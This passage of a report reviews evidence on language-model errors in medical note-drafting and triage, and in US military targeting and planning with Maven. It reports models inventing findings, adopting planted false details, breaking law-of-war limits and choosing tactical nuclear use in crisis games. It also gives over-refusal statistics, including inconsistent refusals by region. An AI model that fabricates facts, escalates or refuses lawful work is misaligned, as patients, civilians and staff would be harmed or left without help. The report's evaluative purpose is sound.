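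Every system did worse when physicians changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an irrelevant past illness. GPT-5 has a similar weakness with social labels. When Omar's group presented 500 emergency cases under 32 different descriptions of the patient, with the clinical facts unchanged, the model recommended mental-health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. A hospital that tested such a model on only one version of each case would miss this problem.

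Error rates may be higher in emergencies. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that, in a test on stroke treatment, models working alone had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. The NOHARM cases were mostly puzzling rather than urgent, so they can't show whether models err more often in emergencies.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. In a much-quoted test, researchers gave it 60 written cases under 16 different conditions, and it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test forced the model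 to choose one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions. They tested five leading models and blame the format for the failures. Their objection is a good one, since patients don't give a chatbot four options to choose from, but it doesn't establish how often the product fails in real conversations. *No-Harm-Jury* cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patient questions unsafe.

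### How often doctors err on the same tasks

Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' notes averaged one error and four omissions each. GPT-4's notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, which compares well on invented content and is about equal on missing content. But different teams made the two counts, and small differences in what they counted as an omission could produce the gap between 3.8 and four, or hide a larger one.

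*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) found that clinicians rated physicians' notes higher than a model's for handing patients from the emergency department to the next team. On correctness, 91% of the ratings for physicians' notes were a perfect five, against 65% for the model's. Average patient safety scores were 4.50 for physicians' notes and 4.06 for the model's. Neither kind of note got a correctness score below three, so the model's notes were more often slightly wrong than disastrously wrong.

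Other comparisons favour the model. In work by Van Veen and colleagues, cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, the model's summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as the medical expert's in 45% of comparisons and better in 36%. Wu and colleagues tested advice by giving the NOHARM cases to 101 practising generalist physicians. Physicians with only conventional resources scored lower than those with access to AI, who in turn scored lower than many AI systems working alone. The scoring probably helps the models, because it rewards long, complete lists and busy doctors write short plans. Still, a hospital can't assume that its doctors would have produced a safer plan without the software.

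However, average scores don't show that models and doctors make different kinds of errors. A tired doctor may forget to write down an allergy, but is unlikely to record an examination that never took place, as a model might. Readers of medical notes are used to gaps, but have less practice doubting a precise, well-written finding.

### Which results resemble ordinary use

NOHARM most closely resembles a doctor asking for a second opinion, because its questions came from practice and it tested recent models. For note-drafting, the rates of 1.47% and 3.45% from Asgari and colleagues are the most useful starting point, but they come from mock consultations and an old model. Real consultations include interruptions, relatives who answer for the patient, and several languages. The planted-detail tests deliberately provoke errors, so their results help a buyer compare models and instructions but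 do not estimate the share of patients at risk.

None of these studies counted the errors in drafts that a hospital's own doctors received during a working day. Results from Kenyan clinics that used a tool called AI Consult come from live care, but they mainly compare clinicians' errors with and without the tool. A hospital could roughly and cheaply estimate the model's own error rate by having two clinicians check 100 random drafts against the recordings each month, counting both omissions and invented details.

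| Study | Task | Model | Unit counted | Rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from mock consultations | GPT-4 | Sentence in the note | 1.47% hallucinated | 44% could change diagnosis or treatment |
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from mock consultations | GPT-4 | Sentence in the transcript | 3.45% omitted | 17% could change diagnosis or treatment |
| Koenecke and colleagues | Speech to text | Whisper, 2023 | Transcribed segment | About 1% with invented speech | 38% of inventions harmful in themselves |
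| Omar and colleagues | Cases with a planted false detail | Six models | Misleading prompt | 66%; 44% with a cautionary instruction | Any elaboration counts |
| Omar and colleagues | Cases with a planted false detail | GPT-5 | Misleading prompt | 65%; 7.67% with a cautionary instruction | Any adoption or elaboration counts |
| Dennstädt | Finding a false recommendation in a discharge note | 20 models | Misleading prompt | 46.1% accepted | Any acceptance counts |
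| Sapio | Questions about missing images | Claude, GPT-5, Gemini | Case | 18% | Invented diagnosis |
| Wu and colleagues | Advice on specialist questions | 20 models, four clinical products | Case | 2.9% to 24.6% | Potentially severe errors only |
| University of Nebraska Medical Center | Triage of written emergency cases | ChatGPT Health | Response to an emergency | 52% not urgent enough | Could delay emergency care |
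| *No-Harm-Jury* | Real questions from patients | Several chatbots | Answer | 5% to 13% | Physicians judged them unsafe |

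## How reliable are they in intelligence analysis, planning and targeting?

Nearly all the public evidence on military reliability comes from tests on invented or historical cases, because nobody outside the US government can check Maven the way a hospital can check a draft note against a recording of the consultation.

### What is public about the Iran campaign

US Central Command used Claude through Maven in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

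Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that people familiar with the operations told CNN that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not directly recommend targets.

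These accounts may partly agree, because "the system" in the Post's report is Maven as a whole. Maven's databases and image-recognition models could produce a list that Claude only sorts or describes. In CSIS's account, Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, describes a larger role for language models, saying they can take in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models and look for patterns over time.

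Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published an error rate for any of Maven's language-model functions. Both declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The final report of the Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is secret, and so is its only recommendation.

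The published figures concern speed. An unnamed official credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but cites no error rate. Even a 1% error rate across 13,000 targets, for example, would mean 130 wrong targets.

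### Turning documents into a plan

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the public test closest to a planning staff's work. It covers mission analysis, the step in which a staff reads everything about a situation and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, including intelligence summaries, orders and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict. The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for judging the results.

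Twenty models, most of them current, wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another language model graded them. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main test, models included a required point 58% of the time when a single document stated it, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer it.

The 58% is the most worrying of these for a staff that wants a reliable summary, because the models had been given the answer. In one crisis, a table named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited that table three times in its brief but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, and an officer who hadn't read the table would have no reason to question it.

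At least 60% of the failures were plain omissions, and only 1.6% were incorrect or unsupported statements, though the automatic sorting left 28% unclassified. GPT-4's clinical notes also contained far more omissions than made-up statements. The models did worst on the steps that require thinking ahead. They met 72% of the requirements on the limits a force must respect, but only 31% of those on what the commander would still need to find out.

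The scoring also penalises specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact:

score = (points earned − points deducted) / points available

A brief earns 9, 5 or 2 points for each required item it includes, depending on the item's importance, and loses 9 or 5 points for each mistake. For example, a brief that earns 360 of 600 available points but makes two 9-point and two 5-point mistakes loses 28 points and scores 332/600, or about 0.55. Muse Spark scored 0.574.

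The marking model found three to five such mistakes in the average brief, but this count is uncertain. In a trial with four trained planners, a majority of the planners found the most serious mistakes in about 9% of the cases checked, while the marking model found them in 45%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the gap to confusing scoring, in which a brief "passed" one of these items by making the mistake, and they corrected 13 items before the main test. The marking model agreed with the planners much more closely on the required points.

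It is also unclear how a human staff would score. No planners wrote briefs for comparison, because one can take a team a week or more. People would also leave things out of a 3,000-word brief. Removing the word limit raised the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, by 0.078 and that of the older GPT-5.4 by 0.123, so some of the omissions were due to the limit. Letting models reason for longer changed their scores by at most 0.08 and did not always improve them.

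### Conflicting reports and disputed judgments

Intelligence reports often contradict one another. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models cope with this by asking them what to do in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality with full information and 0.74 with 40% of the information missing. When the researchers instead replaced 40% of the data points with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, it scored 0.48.

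Models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction. Such a model could read both the old database entry for the militia's storehouse and the new report of a clinic, then write a confident brief based on either one alone. An analyst needs to know about the contradiction, because it is a reason to send a drone for another look.

The exact WARBENCH scores should be read with some caution. Li and colleagues say they ran the tests in January and February 2026, but their list of models includes GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March. The judges were three of the nine tested models. The drop under contradiction is probably too large for either problem to explain, but another team should repeat the test.

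Some intelligence questions have no established correct answer to check a model against. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* summarises a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, who had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives behind past wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. Those rates are hard to interpret without knowing the number of categories, because random guessing would match the team half the time if there were two equally common categories and a tenth of the time if there were ten. Experts also disagree with each other, and the four planners in the MA-Bench trial had an agreement score of only 0.42, where 1 is full agreement.

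Much higher error rates also appear in the military debate. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions, and invent answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. The figures come from HalluLens, a general 2025 test, so they describe older models. Newer results vary just as widely, as the test with made-up microbes showed. Neither test is like an analyst asking about documents uploaded to Maven, where the model can look up the answer.

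### The law of war, and refusals

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know the rules that bind American forces. The researchers took clauses from the Pentagon's law of war manual and ethics regulation, and from a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force. Claude, GPT and Gemini models turned the clauses into questions with three possible answers. People then checked the answers against the source, which left 519 questions.

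GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4% correct, and the small Mistral 7B did worst, with 81.1%. Guessing would score about 33%. The paper counts 21 models but gives scores for only 20, most of them small or old. The newer ones included GPT-5 Mini, at 94.3%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 93.1%, both cheaper and less capable than their developers' leading models.

The multiple-choice format makes the test easier than a military lawyer's job. One question concerns an attack on a building that would probably kill 15 civilians. One wrong answer is that any attack that harms a civilian is forbidden, and the other is that civilians killed incidentally have no protection at all. A careful reader could reject both without knowing the law. A military lawyer has no list of answers and has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive for that particular building.

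Johns and colleagues found that models were better at observing, such as recognising signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values and deciding. They also reported that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action, but didn't say how often. An invented rule could do serious damage in a legal annex, where readers expect exact citations and may not look up each one.

WARBENCH tests something closer to the lawyer's problem, because the models had to recommend an action and could break the law in doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of the decisions where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations across the nine models, and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Models that identified fewer legal limits also broke more of them, which suggests that failing to notice a rule was a bigger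 problem than ignoring one. Asking models to reason first raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

Small models that could run on a laptop complied in only 31% to 38.5% of decisions. When the researchers compressed them further to save memory, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. A unit that carries a small model because it expects to lose its connection therefore can't assume that test results from a large model in a data centre apply to its own.

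Refusing a lawful request is also an error, because it leaves staff without help. In ARMOR, no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, though words such as "engage" seemed to trigger some refusals. Refusals were more common when models had to recommend military action. In WARBENCH, Claude refused 8.1% of scenarios, Gemini 10.3% and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4%. All three refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off nine briefs by Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence. Anthropic's separate models for national security customers may refuse less often, so these rates don't show what Maven's users experienced.

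### What simulated crises can show

Other studies put models in charge of a country. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

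Models of that period could also give different advice on the same crisis. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that each of the five models it tested gave answers that varied in meaning as well as wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The researchers used the default randomness setting, which many ordinary users also get.

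Payne tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders who chose moves at the same time from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents made its moves more extreme.

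These percentages appear to be based on only 14 games per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so a different outcome in one game would change a rate by seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

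A simulation like this can't provide an error rate for a staff tool, because a nuclear crisis has no known correct answers to score the model against. It also tests the model in a role that no one has publicly proposed for Maven. An officer who asks for a summary of troop movements isn't asking the model to win, and can reject what it suggests. High rates of nuclear use in a game are therefore weak evidence about the quality of a target file.

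The results are more useful as a warning about asking models for lists of options. If a model never proposes a concession, a commander who asks for five courses of action may get five forms of pressure, and the missing option is hard to notice. If mentioning a deadline changes the advice, two officers who describe the same crisis differently may get different lists. A staff can test for both problems before relying on the tool by rewording and repeating the request and comparing the answers.

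### Reliable enough for which job?

Anthropic holds that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The company refused to drop a ban on that use from its Pentagon contract. Lyngaas quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as answering that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not specify what level is appropriate.

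Anthropic's objection concerns a weapon with no person in control, while Hegseth's answer concerns who makes the final decision, so both can be right. Neither establishes how often a brief written by Claude misleads the officer who decides. Anthropic also accepted Claude's use in intelligence analysis, which makes sense only if the people who read its output catch enough of the errors. Suppose a tool is wrong about 5% of targets and reviewers catch four in five of those errors. The tool's errors would then remain in 1% of targets, compared with 5% without review. The same model could be acceptable with review and unacceptable without it, but this depends on reviewers actually catching four in five errors.

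The strongest argument for using the software is that people make mistakes too, especially when tired or overloaded. In an Air Force experiment in autumn 2025, human teams took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and evaluators judged 48% of the plans viable. The best of six companies' AI tools was up to 90% faster, and 97% of its plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The officer in charge said his team saw no hallucinations.

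He acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the comparison favoured the software. The problems were deliberately unfamiliar, and one participant had only two years' training. People had to remember about 20 pages of briefing under time pressure, whereas the company with the best tool had reformatted all the data for it beforehand. The 97% figure is for the best of six tools, so it is weak evidence of how a typical one performs. None of the six was ready for operational use, and the Air Force has not said whether any of them used a language model.

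An earlier round had less favorable results. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as people, but in one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid. The Air Force says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that the developers had only two weeks, which was too little time to build in all the checks.

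Maven could also plausibly reduce human error. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the project, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data could give them far more time to question doubtful reports. But this would reduce error only if commanders use the time saved for checking rather than for more targets.

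Suppose a staff used to prepare 100 targets a day and got 2% of them wrong. If better software lets it prepare 1,000 and get 1% wrong, it makes ten mistakes a day instead of two, even though its error rate has halved. In Iran, the US military used at least part of the gain from software to increase the number of targets. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Defense One argues that the process now moves faster than people can validate its steps, and cites the strike on the girls' school at Minab as a sign of this.

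## How far can the surrounding software reduce the errors?

A vendor that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it writes the model's instructions, runs the search and decides what users see. Adding a single cautionary instruction cut the rate at which GPT-5 accepted planted medical details from 65% to under 8%. Vendors can also give the model sources to cite, check each claim against the record, let the system decline doubtful cases, or confine the model to a narrow task with a fixed form of answer.

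### Finding sources and citing them

Before anyone asks a question, the retrieval software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor asks whether a patient has ever had a blood clot, the software converts the question in the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers. Many products also match exact words, which helps with drug names, and use a second model to rank the results. The software labels the best passages and adds them to the prompt. The model includes those labels in its answer, and the software displays each one as a link.

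The quality of the software's search has a large effect on errors. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had a model judge whether a patient's records supported statements from a summary, and compared its verdicts with those of doctors. When the software searched by meaning alone and supplied five facts from the current hospital stay, the model agreed with the doctors on 60.6% of statements. Supplying fifty facts raised agreement to 78.3%, and searching earlier stays as well raised it to 83.2%. Agreement reached 86.0% with word matching and ranking, and 88.8% with the facts in date order. The model was the same throughout, so the gain of 28 percentage points came from the vendor's part of the system.

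Retrieval doesn't eliminate hallucinations, however. In Kim and colleagues' medical tests of early 2025 models, search reduced them, but a substantial number remained. The clinical products in the NOHARM test all used retrieval and had the lowest rates of severe error, but they may also have differed from the plain models in other ways.

A search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and a false passage can match as well as a true one. An analyst who asks about a "militia storehouse" will probably get a six-year-old database entry that uses those words ahead of a new report that calls the building a clinic. Corrections don't fully solve this, because older documents often still contain the mistake. If staff copied a wrong diagnosis into six notes and corrected it in a seventh, the model may receive six passages with the wrong diagnosis and one with the right one. The vendor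 can display dates and rank newer documents higher, but only the hospital or command can correct its own records.

A citation can also be real without supporting the claim. One model-written summary in Chung's study gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had put a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection on a breathing tube. According to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. A link to those notes would have led to a real source that mentioned the tube, so a reader who checked only that the source existed and was on the right subject would have missed the invented reason.

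### Checking each claim against the record

VeriFact is designed to catch errors like that one. It splits a draft into single statements, such as "the patient has a history of lung disease", and splits the patient's notes in the same way. For each statement in the draft, it retrieves up to fifty statements from the notes. A language model then labels the draft's statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the retrieved ones, and gives a reason. In the case of the man with the bile duct infection, VeriFact found support for 27 of 30 statements and flagged the stated reason for the tube as unsupported.

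Chung's team tested VeriFact on summaries for 100 patients from a public set of intensive-care records. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging 13,290 statements, with three clinicians assigned to each. On whole sentences from model-written summaries, VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' majority verdict up to 92.7% of the time. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the same sentences.

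Chung and colleagues say this suggests that the software checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the software. A majority vote cancels out individual errors, so it is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. The 92.7% is also the best result from 72 combinations of settings, all tried on the same patients.

VeriFact's 92.7% agreement with clinicians does not measure the share of errors it catches. If the record supported 90% of the statements in a draft, a checker that approved everything would agree with the clinicians 90% of the time and catch no errors. A hospital needs to know what share of the unsupported statements the checker flags, and how many supported ones it flags by mistake. Such a test is hard to build because clinicians often disagree about which statements are unsupported. Among individual claims in model-written summaries that at least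 one of three clinicians considered unsupported, agreement between the clinicians was only 34%. Selecting disputed claims automatically lowers that figure, but the three still seldom all agreed that a claim was unsupported.

VeriFact's verdict can depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the retrieved facts. It rejected a statement that a patient's confusion came from taking a sleeping pill instead of methadone when the facts were sorted by relevance, but accepted it when the same facts were sorted by time. The notes mostly attributed the confusion to an infection. The same model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, both wrote the summaries and judged them. A second model may also repeat the first one's error. A newer model would probably judge better.

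But a better judge wouldn't remove two of the method's limits. VeriFact checks only what is in the draft, so it can't detect omissions, which were far more common than inventions in GPT-4's clinical notes. It also treats the record as true. If a patient mentions a new symptom and the doctor adds it to the draft, VeriFact will find no support for it in the record. When Chung's team tested summaries that doctors had written with information from outside the available notes, agreement on whether a claim had support fell from about 89% to 79%.

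### Letting the system decline

Evaluating a system that can decline to answer requires two measures: coverage, the share of cases it answers, and error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a tool answers all of 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong. The vendor then sets it to decline whenever its confidence is low, and it answers 700 cases with 21 errors. Coverage is now 70%, the error rate has fallen from 8% to 3%, and staff must handle the other 300 cases.

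Those 300 cases contained 59 of the original 80 errors. The tool's other 241 answers, about four-fifths of the returned work, were right. If staff get 5% of the 300 wrong, they add 15 errors to the 21 that remain, for a total of 36, less than half the original number. The hospital has fewer errors than before as long as staff get fewer than 59 of the 300 wrong, or just under 20%. They will probably do worse on these cases than on average, though, because a case that is hard for the software is often hard for people too.

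A vendor can advertise this tool as "97% accurate" without mentioning coverage, the share of cases it answers. The tool answered only 679 of the 1,000 cases correctly, compared with 920 before the confidence threshold was added. Buyers need both accuracy and coverage, measured on cases the vendor didn't use to choose the threshold.

Real systems fall well short of the example. In OpenAI's comparison on short factual questions, the newer model declined to answer about half, and 54% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 76% for the older model. Other differences between the two models may explain some of that improvement. Declining also doesn't prevent most errors inherited from the sources, because nothing in a clear but outdated entry prompts the model to decline.

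### Narrow tasks and fixed forms

The vendor can also reduce errors by restricting the model's output. The software can ask for one drug at a time instead of a free-text letter, and accept only a name, a dose, a unit and the source document. It can block any reply that doesn't fit this format, then run ordinary checks on each field. VeriFact similarly limits its judge to one of three verdicts.

Breaking text into simple claims made it easier to check. When Chung's team split doctors' summaries at the ends of sentences, 19.8% of the pieces were questions, instructions or fragments that couldn't be judged true or false. When a model rewrote the summaries as single claims in a fixed form, only 0.4% were. The rewriting also introduced errors. For example, one summary listed several tests and the illnesses they had together ruled out, and the model wrote that an ultrasound of the heart had shown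 no infection around the eye.

A form guarantees only the format of an answer, so the dose entered in it can still be wrong. A form can also cause errors, as the compulsory heading for a follow-up appointment did in the made-up discharge letter. Every field should therefore allow "not recorded" as an answer.

Narrowing the task also leaves more of the work undone. In 2019 and 2020, Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built reminders for some common illnesses into its records software, using fixed rules and no language model. Within a year, the reminders and other improvements had raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the rules couldn't cover the variety of patients its clinicians saw, so Penda later turned to a language model.

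### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, reads the notes as a clinician types them and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the clinician can ignore, and red opens a window the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes every decision. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions from Penda that include local guidelines and examples of each colour.

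Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The two groups saw 39,579 patients in total (39,849 in the paper's abstract). A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, rated the notes from 5,666 visits.

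Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. This is a useful improvement, but the panel still found treatment errors in half of the visits. The raters agreed with one another only modestly, so the exact error rates are uncertain. The difference between the groups is more trustworthy because the raters were blinded. However, clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, so some of their apparent improvement may be better record-keeping.

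The workflow seems to have mattered as much as the model. Clinicians had to press a button to use an earlier version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. The final version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Penda also sped up the replies, adjusted the instructions, coached clinicians and told them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues.

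In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Afterwards they were 12.7% lower. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among the others, whose warnings the software recorded but didn't display. Because Penda changed several things at once, the study can't isolate the effect of the coaching. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

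The colours give a rough idea of how well the model could tell good care from bad. This table shows how often the panel found an error in each part of the visit, grouped by the last colour the model gave that part.

| Last colour | History and examination | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

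The colour is a reasonable guide to which visits need a second look for diagnosis and treatment, but it is useless for the choice of tests. Even among visits marked green, the panel found a treatment error in a third.

Patients did not clearly benefit from the tool. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had it said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor measure of care, because patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for help than those who received only appropriate ones. Staff reports showed no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases the tool failed to suggest something safer. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should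 not have had.

A later trial had a better measure of patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, where 103 clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Experts decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. The trial found no significant difference in patient outcomes, although the tool improved clinicians' notes and recommendations, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial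 therefore leaves open whether the tool helps patients a little or not at all. The tool costs four cents per patient, so even a small benefit might justify using it.

### Who measured the improvement

OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, helped to analyse it and chose the physicians on the panel. Its announcement, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), gives the reductions in errors and concludes that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". The study's results don't fully support that conclusion. Better use of the tool clearly helped, but the model also gave a green rating to many visits in which physicians found errors.

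The 2026 trial was more independent of OpenAI. The global health organisation PATH sponsored it with money from the Gates Foundation, and a separate panel of six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes, though some of Penda's staff were still co-authors. The trial's results support the claim that the tool improves what clinicians write down, so OpenAI's involvement is unlikely to explain all of the earlier result.

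Both evaluations judged the quality of care from notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design at two Nigerian clinics. Physicians on site examined the same patients as the health workers, then judged the plans made with and without a model's feedback. Laboratory tests provided a further check that didn't depend on how fully the health workers wrote their notes.

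No published test appears to measure how much retrieval, claim checking, declining to answer or a fixed form reduces errors in a language-model product that armed forces use. The closest public evidence is the Air Force's claim that one change to an algorithm would have prevented most of the invalid recommendations in its earlier experiment. This is an estimate of the repair's effect, and it concerns experimental software.

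The medical results are a poor substitute for military ones. A claim checker for discharge letters can rely on the patient's record being mostly right, and the doctor can ask the patient about anything doubtful. With a target file, the main uncertainty is often whether the record is still true, and finding out may take a new drone flight. Letting the system decline cases is also harder at military speed. If a system declined 30% of the 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day in Iran, it would return 300 files to the staff. In a targeting cell of 20 people, each person would have 15 files to investigate that day, and the cell would still have to review the other 700.

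## Can the person who reviews the output catch the mistakes?

Both the hospital products and Maven leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to notice what the software got wrong. How much this helps depends on two numbers. Let p be the share of outputs that contain an error, and c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The share still wrong after review is

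p × (1 − c)

If a model drafts 1,000 discharge letters and 5% contain an error, 50 faulty letters reach the doctor. If the doctor corrects 60% of those, 30 are fixed and 20, or 2% of all the letters, still go out with an error.

Reviewers can also spoil a correct output. If they wrongly change 1% of the 950 letters that were right, they add nine or ten errors, which brings the total to about 30 instead of 20. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

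Before selling the product, a vendor can estimate how often the model makes mistakes. It can't estimate in the same way how often reviewers will catch them, because that depends on who the reviewers are, how much time they have and what they can look up.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that it leads to two kinds of mistake. A clinician may follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. When a draft leaves something out, the second kind of mistake becomes more likely.

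Rare errors are harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these mistakes with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better model can therefore lower c, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a new version halves p, the share of outputs that are wrong, from 5% to 2.5%, but reviewers catch only 20% of the errors instead of 60% because they now seldom find any. Then 2% of outputs remain wrong, the same as before, while a hospital that assumed c would stay at 60% would expect only 1%. The real drop in c may be much smaller than in this example.

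Checking also takes time. A doctor checking 20 draft notes against recordings of 15-minute consultations would have to listen to five hours of audio. In practice, the doctor reads the draft and relies on memory, which is less reliable for patients seen earlier in the day.

The harder an output is to verify, the more often people defer to it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A doctor who doubts a dose can usually check the drug chart, but a commander with a one-page brief may not have access to the intercepts it is based on. An analyst who does may need a translator to read them.

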